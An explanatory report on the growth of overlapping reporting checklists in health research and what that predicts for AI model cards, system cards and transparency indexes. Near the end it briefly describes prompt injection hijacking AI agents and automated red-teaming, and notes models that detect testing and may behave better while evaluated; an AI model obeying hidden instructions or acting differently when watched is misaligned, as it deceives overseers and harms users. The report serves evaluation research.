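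The merger succeeded on content. None of the 17 source guidelines covered all 37 items in CREMLS, so an author who switched from any one of them to CREMLS would be reminded of facts that the older checklist missed. The median source had 75% of the items on describing data, but only 33% of those on explaining how a model reaches its predictions.

But the older checklists stayed in use. CONSORT-AI, which was one of the 17 sources, and MINIMAR, which scored too low to be one, are both in EQUATOR's catalogue. Klement and El Emam worked from published articles and had no authority over the teams that wrote the older checklists, so their own guideline increased the total from 27 to 28.

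A merger adds one new guideline, so it reduces the total only if at least two old ones go out of use, and usually only their owners can withdraw them. The total fell by one when the two groups of 1994 gave up their separate lists. It stayed the same when CONSORT 2025 replaced CONSORT 2010. It rose by one with CREMLS, because none of the guidelines it combined went out of use.

Even if their owners had been willing, most of the guidelines that CREMLS drew on could not have been withdrawn, because CREMLS covers less than they do. Klement and El Emam limited it to tests on stored data and to "shadow mode", in which a model runs alongside normal care without influencing it. They left out items on conducting clinical trials, so it could not replace CONSORT-AI, and they also left out items specific to images and free text. By their count, 23% of the articles in the journal JMIR AI analysed structured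 data, such as tables of test results, while 35% analysed text and 11% images. The narrow scope kept the checklist manageable, but researchers in other areas still needed the old guidelines.

TRIPOD's developers, whose checklist is another of the 17 sources, were better able to retire an old checklist. When they published an AI version in 2024, they could tell authors to stop using the 2015 checklist, because they had developed it and the new version covered the same subject. This kept the number of checklists from rising but did not reduce it.

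### Restricting new extensions

Moher and colleagues want to reduce the number of CONSORT and SPIRIT extensions, which they think confuse and burden authors. The CONSORT and SPIRIT executive has created a request form on which developers must justify a new extension against several criteria. It would prefer that researchers make better use of the existing guidelines instead of writing new ones for particular types of trial. The editorial announcing the plan gives no target or deadline.

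Under the rules in its *Reporting guidelines under development*, the EQUATOR Network sends any request to register an extension to the developers of the original guideline and posts the project only if they approve. It also uses the registration form to look for overlap with other guidelines.

Since the announcement in April 2025, teams have registered at least nine projects to write or update extensions for reporting trials, according to the EQUATOR Network's list as of August 2026.

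| Registered | Subject | New or update |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Trials testing whether a treatment is equivalent to, or no worse than, another | Update for CONSORT, new for SPIRIT |
| May 2025 | Studies that deliberately infect volunteers | New |
| May 2025 | Acupuncture (STRICTA III) | Update |
| June 2025 | Trials using organoids | New |
| July 2025 | Acupuncture (CONSORT-A 2026) | Update |
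| November 2025 | Herbal medicines and natural products | Update |
| April 2026 | Trials that people join remotely | New, for CONSORT and SPIRIT |
| June 2026 | Trials under everyday or tightly controlled conditions | Update |
| August 2026 | Bloodletting | New |

Five of the nine update existing extensions, which fits the executive's plan to align them with the 2025 checklists. Moher is the contact for the update registered in June 2026. These updates keep the guidance current but do not reduce the number of extensions. The two acupuncture projects, run from Beijing and Guangzhou, both appear to update the same 2010 guidance, which could then have two successors.

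The other four projects are entirely new. If EQUATOR followed its own rule, the CONSORT group approved them. The register also has four new CONSORT extensions from 2024, on dog-assisted therapy, social work, environmental outcomes and the harms of herbal medicines. These numbers don't suggest a decline, but they are too small to show a trend. The register lists only projects that went ahead, so it doesn't show how many teams the request form discouraged.

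The executive does not oppose every new extension. Some of its members are involved in the one on environmental outcomes, which is described in *Protocol for development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions*. Moher and Chan also co-wrote *CONSORT-Children and Adolescents (CONSORT-C) 2026 extension statement* (Baba, Smith and colleagues, 2026). That extension adds 13 items to CONSORT, and its counterpart for protocols adds 17 to SPIRIT, according to *SPIRIT-C and CONSORT-C* from CRESS, a research centre in Paris. But the protocol extension had been on EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials protocols* since 2014, so its publication in 2026 is weak evidence about the new policy.

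The extension for dog-assisted therapy, which its developers registered in January 2024 and published in April 2026, also predates the policy, but it is still a good example of what people would have to decide from a request form. In *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials*, Hall, Shoesmith and colleagues (2026) had found 33 randomised trials in mental health and neurodevelopmental conditions. They wrote 71 extra items, 36 for protocols and 35 for reports. Some, such as who is responsible for the dog's welfare, have no place in a general checklist.

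However, the 33 trials reported on average only 48.6% of what the general CONSORT checklist covers. Getting their authors to report the rest would probably help readers more than adding the 35 new items. This is essentially Moher and colleagues' argument for better use of existing guidelines.

The development process did little to limit the list. In the Delphi survey, participants could vote an item out if at least 70% rated it unimportant and fewer than 15% rated it critical, but no item met that standard in any of the three rounds. Most participants were researchers in animal-assisted therapy, who had good reason to find each detail interesting. A request form reviewed by people outside the field could provide the check that was missing, but only if the reviewers refuse some requests, and a team they refuse can still publish its items under another name.

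Hall and colleagues' experience is more encouraging for the plan to update old extensions. They had drafted their items for the earlier versions of SPIRIT and CONSORT, then matched them to the 2025 checklists. They did not have to reword any existing items and added just one to the CONSORT list. Other extensions may be harder to convert, as the six CONSORT-AI items on interventions show, but some developers could probably convert theirs quickly.

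### Ranking the items

Ranking a checklist's items keeps them all but lets authors and editors see which to deal with first. ARRIVE 2.0, the 2020 version of the guideline for animal experiments, divides its items into an "Essential 10" and a "Recommended Set" of 11 more. Readers need the essential items, which include sample size, random assignment, blinding, outcome measures and statistical methods, to judge whether to trust a result. The recommended items include housing and husbandry.

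ARRIVE 2.0's division of its items by priority addresses a weakness found in the trial at PLOS ONE, where requesting a checklist improved only the reporting of husbandry. An editor with time to check only ten items can check the higher-priority set, which includes blinding but not cage lighting.

That trial used the original ARRIVE checklist, so it cannot show whether ranking helps. Authors may treat "recommended" items as optional, but adherence to the old checklist was already poor, so ranking may not make it much worse. Ranking also does not help an author who has to combine several guidelines, unless the guidelines' developers rank items in a compatible way.

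### A common form for several publishers

Authors whose papers are rejected often have to fill in a different form for the next journal. The MDAR framework (Materials, Design, Analysis and Reporting) is an attempt to avoid this in the life sciences. A group of journal editors and reproducibility specialists from several publishers began work on it in 2017 and published it in 2021. It sets minimum expectations for describing materials, study design, data and analysis, and comes with a checklist that any journal can adopt.

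Thirteen journals tried a draft of the checklist in 2019. Most authors and editors who gave their opinions found it useful. This suggests that journals could use it, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the checklist made papers more complete.

MDAR reduces the number of forms only if journals drop their own. It does not replace specialised guidelines such as ARRIVE or CONSORT, since its checklist has a place for authors to state whether they followed one. Authors reporting a clinical trial could therefore have to complete MDAR in addition to the CONSORT checklist.

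### Catalogues and redesigned guidelines

A catalogue can help authors find the right guideline and show developers which ones already exist. In 2008, biologists tried to go further with MIBBI (Minimum Information for Biological and Biomedical Investigations). Separate groups had written checklists for different laboratory techniques, and these overlapped because most experiments share steps such as preparing a sample. MIBBI's portal listed the checklists, and its Foundry was meant to rework them into modules that fit together without repetition.

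The portal lasted longer than the plan for modules. Its contents passed to a larger catalogue, BioSharing, which later became FAIRsharing and now covers databases and data policies as well as reporting standards. Developers can list a checklist with little effort, but to turn it into a module they would have had to give up some control over its wording and accept other groups' decisions.

EQUATOR's catalogue makes guidelines easier to find but has the same limit, because authors still have to choose among them, and many in the WebCONSORT trial chose wrongly. By 2015 EQUATOR was working with a start-up, Penelope, on a web tool to help authors identify the relevant guidelines. If an author describes the study correctly, such a tool can hide the irrelevant entries, which for that author is almost as good as removing them.

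Harwood set out to make the guidelines themselves easier to use. Harwood drew on earlier research, workshops and focus groups to identify 32 influences on authors that needed to change and 128 ideas for changing them. Harwood then defined 63 components of a redesign and built 46 of them into a prototype website that included a new home page for EQUATOR and a new version of SRQR, a guideline for qualitative research. Until then, SRQR had been available as a checklist that authors could not edit, with its explanations in a supplementary file.

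Harwood identified 53 possible improvements to the prototype by interviewing authors about it, watching them use it while they thought aloud, and examining what they wrote. Harwood has also built a platform on which other developers can publish guidelines in the same format, and has funding for a feasibility study of whether authors submitting to journals find the platform acceptable and usable. A test of whether authors report more would come later, so the effect on adherence has not yet been measured.

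The platform could even increase the number of guidelines. Harwood notes that developers usually lack the money, time and skills to create user-friendly resources. Removing that obstacle helps developers of unnecessary guidelines as much as other developers.

In 2015, the editors of PLOS Medicine thought that the number of checklists might not matter if guidelines became writing aids as common as citation software. Authors would answer questions as they wrote, and the software would record where each item appeared in machine-readable form. The COBWEB trial showed that such prompts can work, at least for students. But a tool that combines many guidelines still has to reconcile their wording, or authors will answer the same question several times.

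### Moving detail out of the article

Another way to reduce the burden is to spread a study's reporting across several documents. Hopewell and colleagues want authors to address each CONSORT item "somewhere in the article", but encourage online supplements for details that do not fit. Mayo-Wilson proposes treating a trial report as a collection of documents: the article, the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, the code and, where law and ethics allow, individual participants' data. Future versions of SPIRIT and CONSORT would specify which documents must exist and what each should contain. He suggests building on the Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, which he helped write. They describe seven practices that let others verify a study.

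In the chatbot trial described earlier, the article could summarise how the chatbot worked and link to a permanent copy of the prompts, settings and code. The team would describe the settings once, where another team would look for them, leaving more room in the article for the results. Chan and colleagues see a similar benefit in protocols. If ethics committees, funders, regulators and journals all accepted SPIRIT, one protocol could meet the requirements of several of them.

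Researchers would still have to report the same number of facts, and readers would have to open more files to find them. The files must also exist and be accessible. Most reports of the medical AI trials did not explain how to get the full protocol, and Moher and colleagues acknowledge that data sharing is uncommon in biomedical research. If a journal cut the methods section before requiring the other documents, readers could end up with less information than they have now.

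Checking would become harder too, since an editor would have to look for an item in several documents. Mayo-Wilson wants objective criteria for whether authors have reported each item, partly so that software, including AI, can help check. Some items would be easy to check, such as the ratio in which investigators assigned patients to groups. For others, such as the background to the trial, the developers would first have to decide how much detail is enough.

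## What health research predicts for AI documents, and where the comparison is weak

Health research has hundreds of overlapping reporting checklists that authors follow only in part. This is partly because anyone can publish a checklist, nobody can withdraw another team's, and researchers mostly report on their own work. The same conditions exist for AI documents and might lead to the same result.

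Similar conditions do not guarantee a similar result, though. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) distinguishes analogies that predict a fact from analogies that suggest a line of research. The physicist George Gamow gave biologists a way to look for the relation between DNA and amino acids when he treated it as a code-breaking problem, although he did not find the code himself. Ratti and Zuchowski, who are philosophers, think medicine can guide the testing of machine learning in this second way. Drugs and machine-learning systems are both hard to understand from the inside, but the same kind of trial may not work for both. The same caution applies to documents. Health research gives a reason to look for five patterns in AI, but only evidence from AI can show whether they exist.

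### Five predictions and how each could fail

1. New templates will appear faster than old ones go out of use. The prediction fails if, over two years or so, companies and template authors drop at least as many templates as other teams launch. Launches alone settle nothing. *EvalCards* (2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), both about reporting the results of AI tests, appeared seven months apart, but what matters is how many older templates people stopped using in the meantime.

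2. Templates will converge on a core of topics while their labels and formats diverge, as happened with guidelines for medical AI. Two findings would count against this: a comparison in which few topics appear in at least half of the templates, or a set of templates with the same headings in the same order.

3. Most teams will publish a template without testing it on users. A test here means that people try a draft on real documents and the team reports what happened, so comments from experts do not count. The prediction fails if more than half of new templates come with such a test. Some cases are borderline. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its developers, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, collected comments from 23 experts, then had five people score two published reports with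 a late draft, and clarified the wording. This tested whether readers can apply the 28 criteria, but not whether a company's staff can write a report from them.

4. Companies will promise more than their documents contain, and the gap will narrow mainly where someone checks. Complete documents from companies that nobody checks would count against this. So would a gap that closes equally fast with and without checking.

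5. A consolidated template will add one to the total unless the owners of older templates withdraw them. Part of this is arithmetic. The part that can fail is the expectation that owners will keep their templates, as they did after the CREMLS merger. It fails if a consolidated template leads the owners of two or more older ones to retire them. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reject the idea of a wholly new standard because it "adds another framework to an already crowded landscape". They then propose a core of 20 to 30 fields to sit on top of model cards and system cards, which retires neither.

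### AI ethics principles as an earlier case

AI has already had one boom in voluntary documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 statements of ethical principles for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, 88% of them published after 2016. By April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, had catalogued more than 160. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, collected 200.

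Only part of the increase from 84 to 200 documents reflects growth, because Corrêa and colleagues combined two existing lists, one of them AlgorithmWatch's, searched for more documents in five languages, and included robotics and data science. Of their 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, and 61 from 2018 alone. The number of new statements per year therefore seems to have peaked, unlike the number of new health guidelines, although the sample relies on a list last updated in April 2020 and would miss some later statements.

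The 84 statements that Jobin and colleagues examined shared a few terms, but no principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Under transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of the system's limits, the use of data, or investments in AI. The same term covered different content, whereas medical AI guidelines often used different wording for similar content. So anyone who measures convergence in AI documents has to compare what the sections contain as well as their headings.

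Few of the statements came with a way to enforce or apply them. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the documents in AlgorithmWatch's catalogue. In the 2023 review, 2% of documents offered practical tools for applying the principles. AlgorithmWatch had no dedicated funding for its catalogue, could not get volunteers to keep it going, and stopped taking submissions in April 2024. The catalogue, *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), is now an archive. Its description gives a total of 173 guidelines, but AlgorithmWatch's front page for it gives 167.

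It is harder to say whether the principles changed what developers did. Hagendorff, who reviewed 22 major guidelines, asks whether they affect decisions in AI development and answers, "No, most often not." *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also reports little evidence that the principles changed how developers design AI systems, but it cites *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) for this and adds no new evidence. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites the same article to warn that a company can publish an ethics statement in place of real accountability.

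Haas and Gießler argue, however, that the guidelines shaped expectations, since companies now discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce a system. Scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data without consent, which came to light in 2018, could have had the same effect. Puhlfürß and colleagues later condensed 26 AI ethics guidelines into 43 requirements for model documentation and based a revised model card on those requirements.

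More specific promises followed in 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from those commitments. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. The scores probably understate what companies did, because they cover only what each company had published by the end of 2024, and just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company that secured its models well but published nothing about it would score zero on security.

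### Arguments for and against the comparison

Mittelstadt argues against expecting AI to follow medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to the patient. They also have centuries of professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing, and bodies that can punish them. In 2019, AI developers lacked these things or had much weaker versions of them.

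All four differences concern how doctors treat patients, while reporting guidelines concern how authors inform readers. A trial report's author does not owe readers the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient, and trial reports leave out important facts despite medicine's long history. Mittelstadt's complaint that words like "fairness" hide disagreement also applies less to a template that covers the model's version or the number of test questions. His point about accountability does apply to reporting, but it suggests that AI documents will fall further short than health papers, which would strengthen the prediction of a gap between promise and practice.

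McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies present their safety tests in the style of scientific papers but often leave out basic methods. They argue that other fields had the same problem and benefited from reporting standards, with CONSORT as their first example, though they accept that not every lesson will transfer. The problems are similar, but "benefited" overstates the improvement in health research. Trial reports in journals that endorse CONSORT are only modestly more complete, and a compulsory form that nobody checked had almost no effect.

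Details of a test on biological weapons could help an attacker, a problem that trial reports seldom raise. Under STREAM, a company may therefore leave such details out if it shows them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. Anyone who scores AI documents for completeness has to allow for the possibility that a missing fact was left out responsibly.

For medical AI, *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) includes a crosswalk between model cards and health research reporting guidelines such as DECIDE-AI and the AI version of TRIPOD. For example, a developer can report results for different groups of patients in a model card, and a researcher can then use them in a paper. The crosswalk is good evidence that the contents overlap, but it doesn't show whether companies will behave like researchers.

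Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, treat their 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, as an addition to the health guidelines. They audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of those available in full gave the date of the test. They justify the checklist by saying that none of the existing guidelines they list, including TRIPOD-LLM, applies to the most common kind of study, which tests a named model on a practical task. This claim is fair for law or programming but too broad for health care, where TRIPOD-LLM covers such studies. They also want journal editors to enforce the checklist, which could work for academic papers but not for a system card on a company's website.

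A common objection to the comparison is that AI systems change over time, unlike drugs. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) accepts drug development as a rough guide, but warns that updates and retraining can change an AI system after its evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly objects that CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI assume static treatments and well-established regulators. It offers 33 new guidelines for trials of how access to AI affects people's performance.

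This criticism of the health guidelines goes too far. CONSORT-AI has an item on the software's version, which the same article says covers updates. CONSORT also has an extension for non-drug treatments such as surgery, which vary with the person who delivers them. The objection is stronger when applied to the document itself. A model card describes a product that people are still using, so it can become wrong without anyone editing it, whereas a trial report stays accurate because it describes events that are over.

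### Which way the differences push

Many thousands of researchers write up health studies, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. One outsider could read every system card those companies publish, which makes checking easier and should narrow the gap between what they promise and what they do. The companies could also agree on a format, though each is large enough to insist on its own. Their small number doesn't limit how many templates exist, because academics and lawmakers write many of them. On Hugging Face, where any developer can post a model, the authors are as scattered as those in health research.

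Companies that describe their own products have a reason to leave out bad news, which should widen the gap. But drug companies also run trials of their own products, so the two fields differ less in this respect than they seem to. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

Competition adds a problem that documentation cannot fix. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), proposals such as model cards deal with one model at a time and do not account for what happens once test scores help to sell products. A developer that trains for the test can fill in every field truthfully and still lead buyers to overrate the model. When Dave and colleagues kept the test questions and their weighting secret in a simulation of the AI market, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but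 further from it on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis to investigate, not a forecast.

The lack of an editor probably matters most. The more promising interventions in health journals relied on someone who could send a manuscript back, but an AI company can publish its system card whenever it likes. Outsiders can still check the documentation cheaply after publication. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total, whereas the template trial relied on hours of experts' time. But a company that gets a low score does not have to add anything.

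Some jurisdictions now require certain documents by law and set penalties, which should narrow the gap for whatever the law covers. These laws may also increase the number of templates, because each legislature can write its own, and a company that sells in several jurisdictions has to satisfy them all.

AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, as Gringras and Salahshoor note, while a formal health guideline can take years to develop. A documentation template that took as long would be several models behind when it came out, so the people writing it have a strong reason to skip user testing. The fast pace may also cause old templates to fall out of use without anyone withdrawing them, which would slow the growth in the number that AI developers actually face.

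Staff at the large companies also get far more practice than most trial investigators. Anthropic, for example, published two system cards about two months apart in 2026. People who write a document every few months can learn what belongs in it, which should make their documents more complete. Each company also develops a house format that it will be reluctant to abandon, so formats may stay different even if the contents converge. But practice helps only so much, because one person rarely writes the whole document. McCaslin and colleagues describe many in-house teams and outside testers working under intense time pressure, and Mamirov and colleagues add that engineers, safety staff and communications staff usually work separately. The person who knows the format may have to get the facts from someone who has already moved on to the next model.

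## Model cards and system cards: many templates, uneven contents

There are separate templates for documenting an AI product's data, its trained model, the finished product and its tests. The best known are Datasheets for Datasets, model cards, IBM's FactSheets and system cards. Newer ones include Eval Factsheets, STREAM, Fairness Cards and AID-RT, the model card for radiotherapy.

| Template | Year | What it documents | What it adds |
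|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | 2018 | A dataset | Who collected the data, how and why |
| Model cards | 2019 | A trained model | Intended uses, and test results for different groups of people |
| FactSheets | 2019 | An AI service, which may combine several models | Security, and upkeep after release |
| System cards | 2022 | A product in use | How models and other components work together |
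| Eval Factsheets | 2025 | A test | What the test measures, how it works and how reliable it is |
| STREAM | 2025 | Tests for one kind of risk | Criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests |
| Fairness Cards | 2026 | One concern | A document devoted to fairness |
| AID-RT | 2026 | AI in one medical field | A model card adapted to radiotherapy |

Most of these proposals address a gap in earlier ones. Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet because machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset, whereas electronics makers had long supplied a datasheet with every component. But a datasheet can't show how well a model trained on the data performs, or for whom, so Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card. IBM's researchers pointed out that customers often buy a service that combines several models and never deal with those models directly. Meta made a similar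 case for system cards in 2022, and its first card covered the ranking of Instagram's feed.

Eval Factsheets argues that evaluations lack the structured templates that datasets and models have. Several concurrent proposals address this gap, including EvalCards and Evaluation Cards.

Templates for different objects, like datasets and models, can repeat one another less than health guidelines such as CONSORT and its extensions, which all apply to the same paper. If ten models use the same dataset, its owners can write one datasheet and the ten model cards can link to it. This advantage disappears when a company puts everything into one long document, as the largest AI developers tend to do, because templates for data, tests and individual risks then all apply to parts of that document.

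### What developers put in their cards

The largest study of model cards, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. The team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. Developers may therefore benefit from writing a good card, even if nobody checks it.

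Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face cards in late 2025, along with documents for five leading commercial models. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias or unsuitable uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. According to a caption in the article, safety-critical categories are often below 50%, but interpretability is the only category for which the text gives a figure that low.

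Many of the cards that mentioned safety or bias did so superficially. Mamirov and colleagues distinguished "detailed" coverage from a bare mention, which helps explain how a card can mention every expected topic and still be of little use.

The two samples are very different, which may explain why the high figure for evaluation seems to contradict Liang and colleagues. Mamirov and colleagues chose cards to span many types and sizes of model but do not explain how they selected them. If they picked fairly well-known models, the cards would be better than average. They also cite the 2024 study as proof that Hugging Face is representative of AI documentation in general, which a study of Hugging Face alone cannot show.

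These results fit the prediction that AI documents would share core topics but label them differently. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names across the sample. After using software to group similar names, they counted 97 names for sections on usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and 8 for the licence. Searching for a single heading would therefore not be enough to collect the intended uses of 100 models automatically.

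However, the 97 names for usage may not all label the same thing. On Hugging Face, "How to use" often introduces a few lines of code, while "Intended use" describes purposes, and matching by name could group them together. The percentages are also weaker evidence of a shared core than they seem, since the team chose its 11 categories because they recurred in the cards.

Mamirov and colleagues used their findings to build a scoring framework, the AI Transparency Atlas, which they also propose as the basis for a common template. They describe it as having 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. The weights in the table add up to 100%, so the scores may be sound even though the count is wrong.

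They report that 50 models together lost 148 points for missing information on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 on child safety. Each of these subsections is worth 4 points per model, or 200 for all 50, so the models lost 74%, 62% and 58% of the available points.

Those are large gaps, but the claim that safety has the largest deficits depends partly on the weights. Energy use is worth only 1 point, so even if none of the 50 models had any information on it, it would lose only 50 points in total and still rank far below deception.

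### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a longer record. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published it three times. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

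| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index's team | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies, and the team for the other six | 41 |

Much of the 2024 rise and the 2025 fall in Foundation Model Transparency Index scores comes from changes in how the team measured transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the fall as a reversal of the progress made in 2024. That year, companies could earn points by putting unpublished facts in the reports they wrote for the Index, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each.

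For 2025, the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept 9 unchanged. Some of the new versions are stricter. A company could once get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the last stage of training.

The group of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5, which pulled down the overall average. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven had lower scores in 2025 and two had higher ones. The project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives enough detail to calculate that the nine companies' scores fell by an average of five or six points. That is about a third of the overall drop of 17 points, and it still includes the effect of the stricter indicators.

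Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither company repeated its disclosure in 2025. Only 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%.

(The 2025 article prints two scores for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and two for Meta, 28 and 31. Only the higher pair gives the published average of 40.69.)

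The scores range from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so low transparency is partly a choice. IBM got all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, and it was the only company to disclose the sources of its licensed data. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, which build products on the models and may demand such details. However, Amazon, the only other company that sells mainly to businesses, scored 39.

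Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, even though they publish model cards. The indicators are demanding. One requires the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, so a card that gives the inputs and outputs but not the size earns no point for that indicator.

Companies also gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the indicators. Google argued that details of training data could help someone poison that data, and that figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets when combined with other facts. These reasons are more convincing for some indicators than others. IBM's disclosures show that publication is possible, but IBM has less to lose if a rival copies its model.

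The Index also offers some evidence that checking can improve disclosure. After the team sent each company its draft scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. This resembles what happened in health journals when somebody told authors exactly what was missing. But a company can raise its score through its report to the team without improving its model card, so people who read only the card may see no difference.

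### How xAI scored both 80 and 14

In the Atlas, xAI is among the providers with the most complete documentation, at about 80%, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. In the Index, which published its results the same month, xAI ties for last with 14 out of 100.

| | Atlas | Index |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | 50 models, averaged by provider | 13 companies, each on one main model |
| Evidence on xAI | A web search of public documents | A report the team compiled from what xAI had published |
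| Scorers | Three language models, by majority vote | Two researchers, who discuss disagreements |
| Possible marks | Detailed, mentioned or absent | Yes or no |
| Weight of risks, safety tests and safeguards | 49% | 15% |
| xAI's score | About 80% | 14% |

The Index scored Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025, whereas the Atlas's review of leading models used the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, so xAI had published more about safety by the time Mamirov and colleagues searched.

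Timing explains only a small part of the gap. xAI earned 2 of the Index's 15 points for risks and safeguards. If it had earned all 15, its total would have risen from 14 to 27.

The weights matter more. A card that covers everything in the Atlas in detail except the training data (15%) and the hardware, software and energy used (5%) scores 80%. In the Index, the developer of that card could lose all 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs. It would also miss most of the 36 points for use and effects unless it had published things that model cards rarely contain, such as usage statistics, a whistleblower policy and a procedure for reporting misuse.

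The Grok 4.1 card only partly fits this example, because Mamirov and colleagues say it concentrates on transparency about data and training as well as refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous capabilities. The Atlas gives 10% of its marks to weapons and cyber risks, but only 3% to refusals and adversarial robustness together. General statements about training data could also earn marks in the Atlas but not in the Index, which requires specifics such as the five largest sources of each kind of data. Meta and Anthropic also do much better in the Atlas than in the Index, where Meta scored 31 and Anthropic scored 46.

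The Atlas's scores may also be too high, because language models did both the searching and the scoring. Mamirov and colleagues ran their system on many kinds of model but did not compare its scores with those of human experts. They also do not state how many points a bare mention earns, or what happens when the three language models give three different scores.

Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent with people on the six companies whose reports the team wrote itself. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on 8. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, which experts had to remove. A system without expert review would tend to give credit for irrelevant text.

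Which score is more useful depends on the reader. A company deciding whether Grok will refuse dangerous requests might prefer the Atlas. An author who wants to know whether xAI trained on her books would learn more from the Index, in which xAI scored zero for how it acquires data. Neither project tests whether the published information is true.

### System cards from autumn 2026

The newest system cards are far longer than the model card Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, put Anthropic's card for two Claude 4 models at 122 pages, only two of which covered tests by outsiders. By June 2026, the company's latest card had 319 pages, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the reviewer admitted to skipping parts of the card. The September card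 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is shorter but has more than 200 pages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after that card, is a web page of about 248,000 characters, or roughly 80 to 100 pages of plain text. Google instead divided its material on Gemini 4 Argon among a model card, a separate safety report and a blog post on its approach, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Anyone who compared only the model cards would wrongly conclude that Google had written very little.

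The headings differ as well. OpenAI begins with a safety overview, followed by sections on data and training, internal use of the model, model safety, and robustness. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) starts with an introduction and the safeguards, followed by "Frontier Safety", which assesses the most serious risks one by one. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons takes up about ten pages. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) has main sections on malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities, although xAI calls the document a "model card" in the introduction.

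The same topic can therefore appear in different places. Google and OpenAI both discuss whether a model detects that it is being tested, which matters because it might behave better during a test than afterwards. Google covers this in its assessment of weapons risks, and OpenAI in a section on alignment.

Results are harder to compare than headings, because developers can test for the same problem in different ways. One such problem is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18.

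OpenAI generated the attacks behind this figure with its own system, GPT-Red, and used the same approach to train the model. The figure can't be compared with another developer's result from a different set of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, also tested the model for OpenAI. If every developer published results from the same outside test, under the same conditions, readers could compare them directly.

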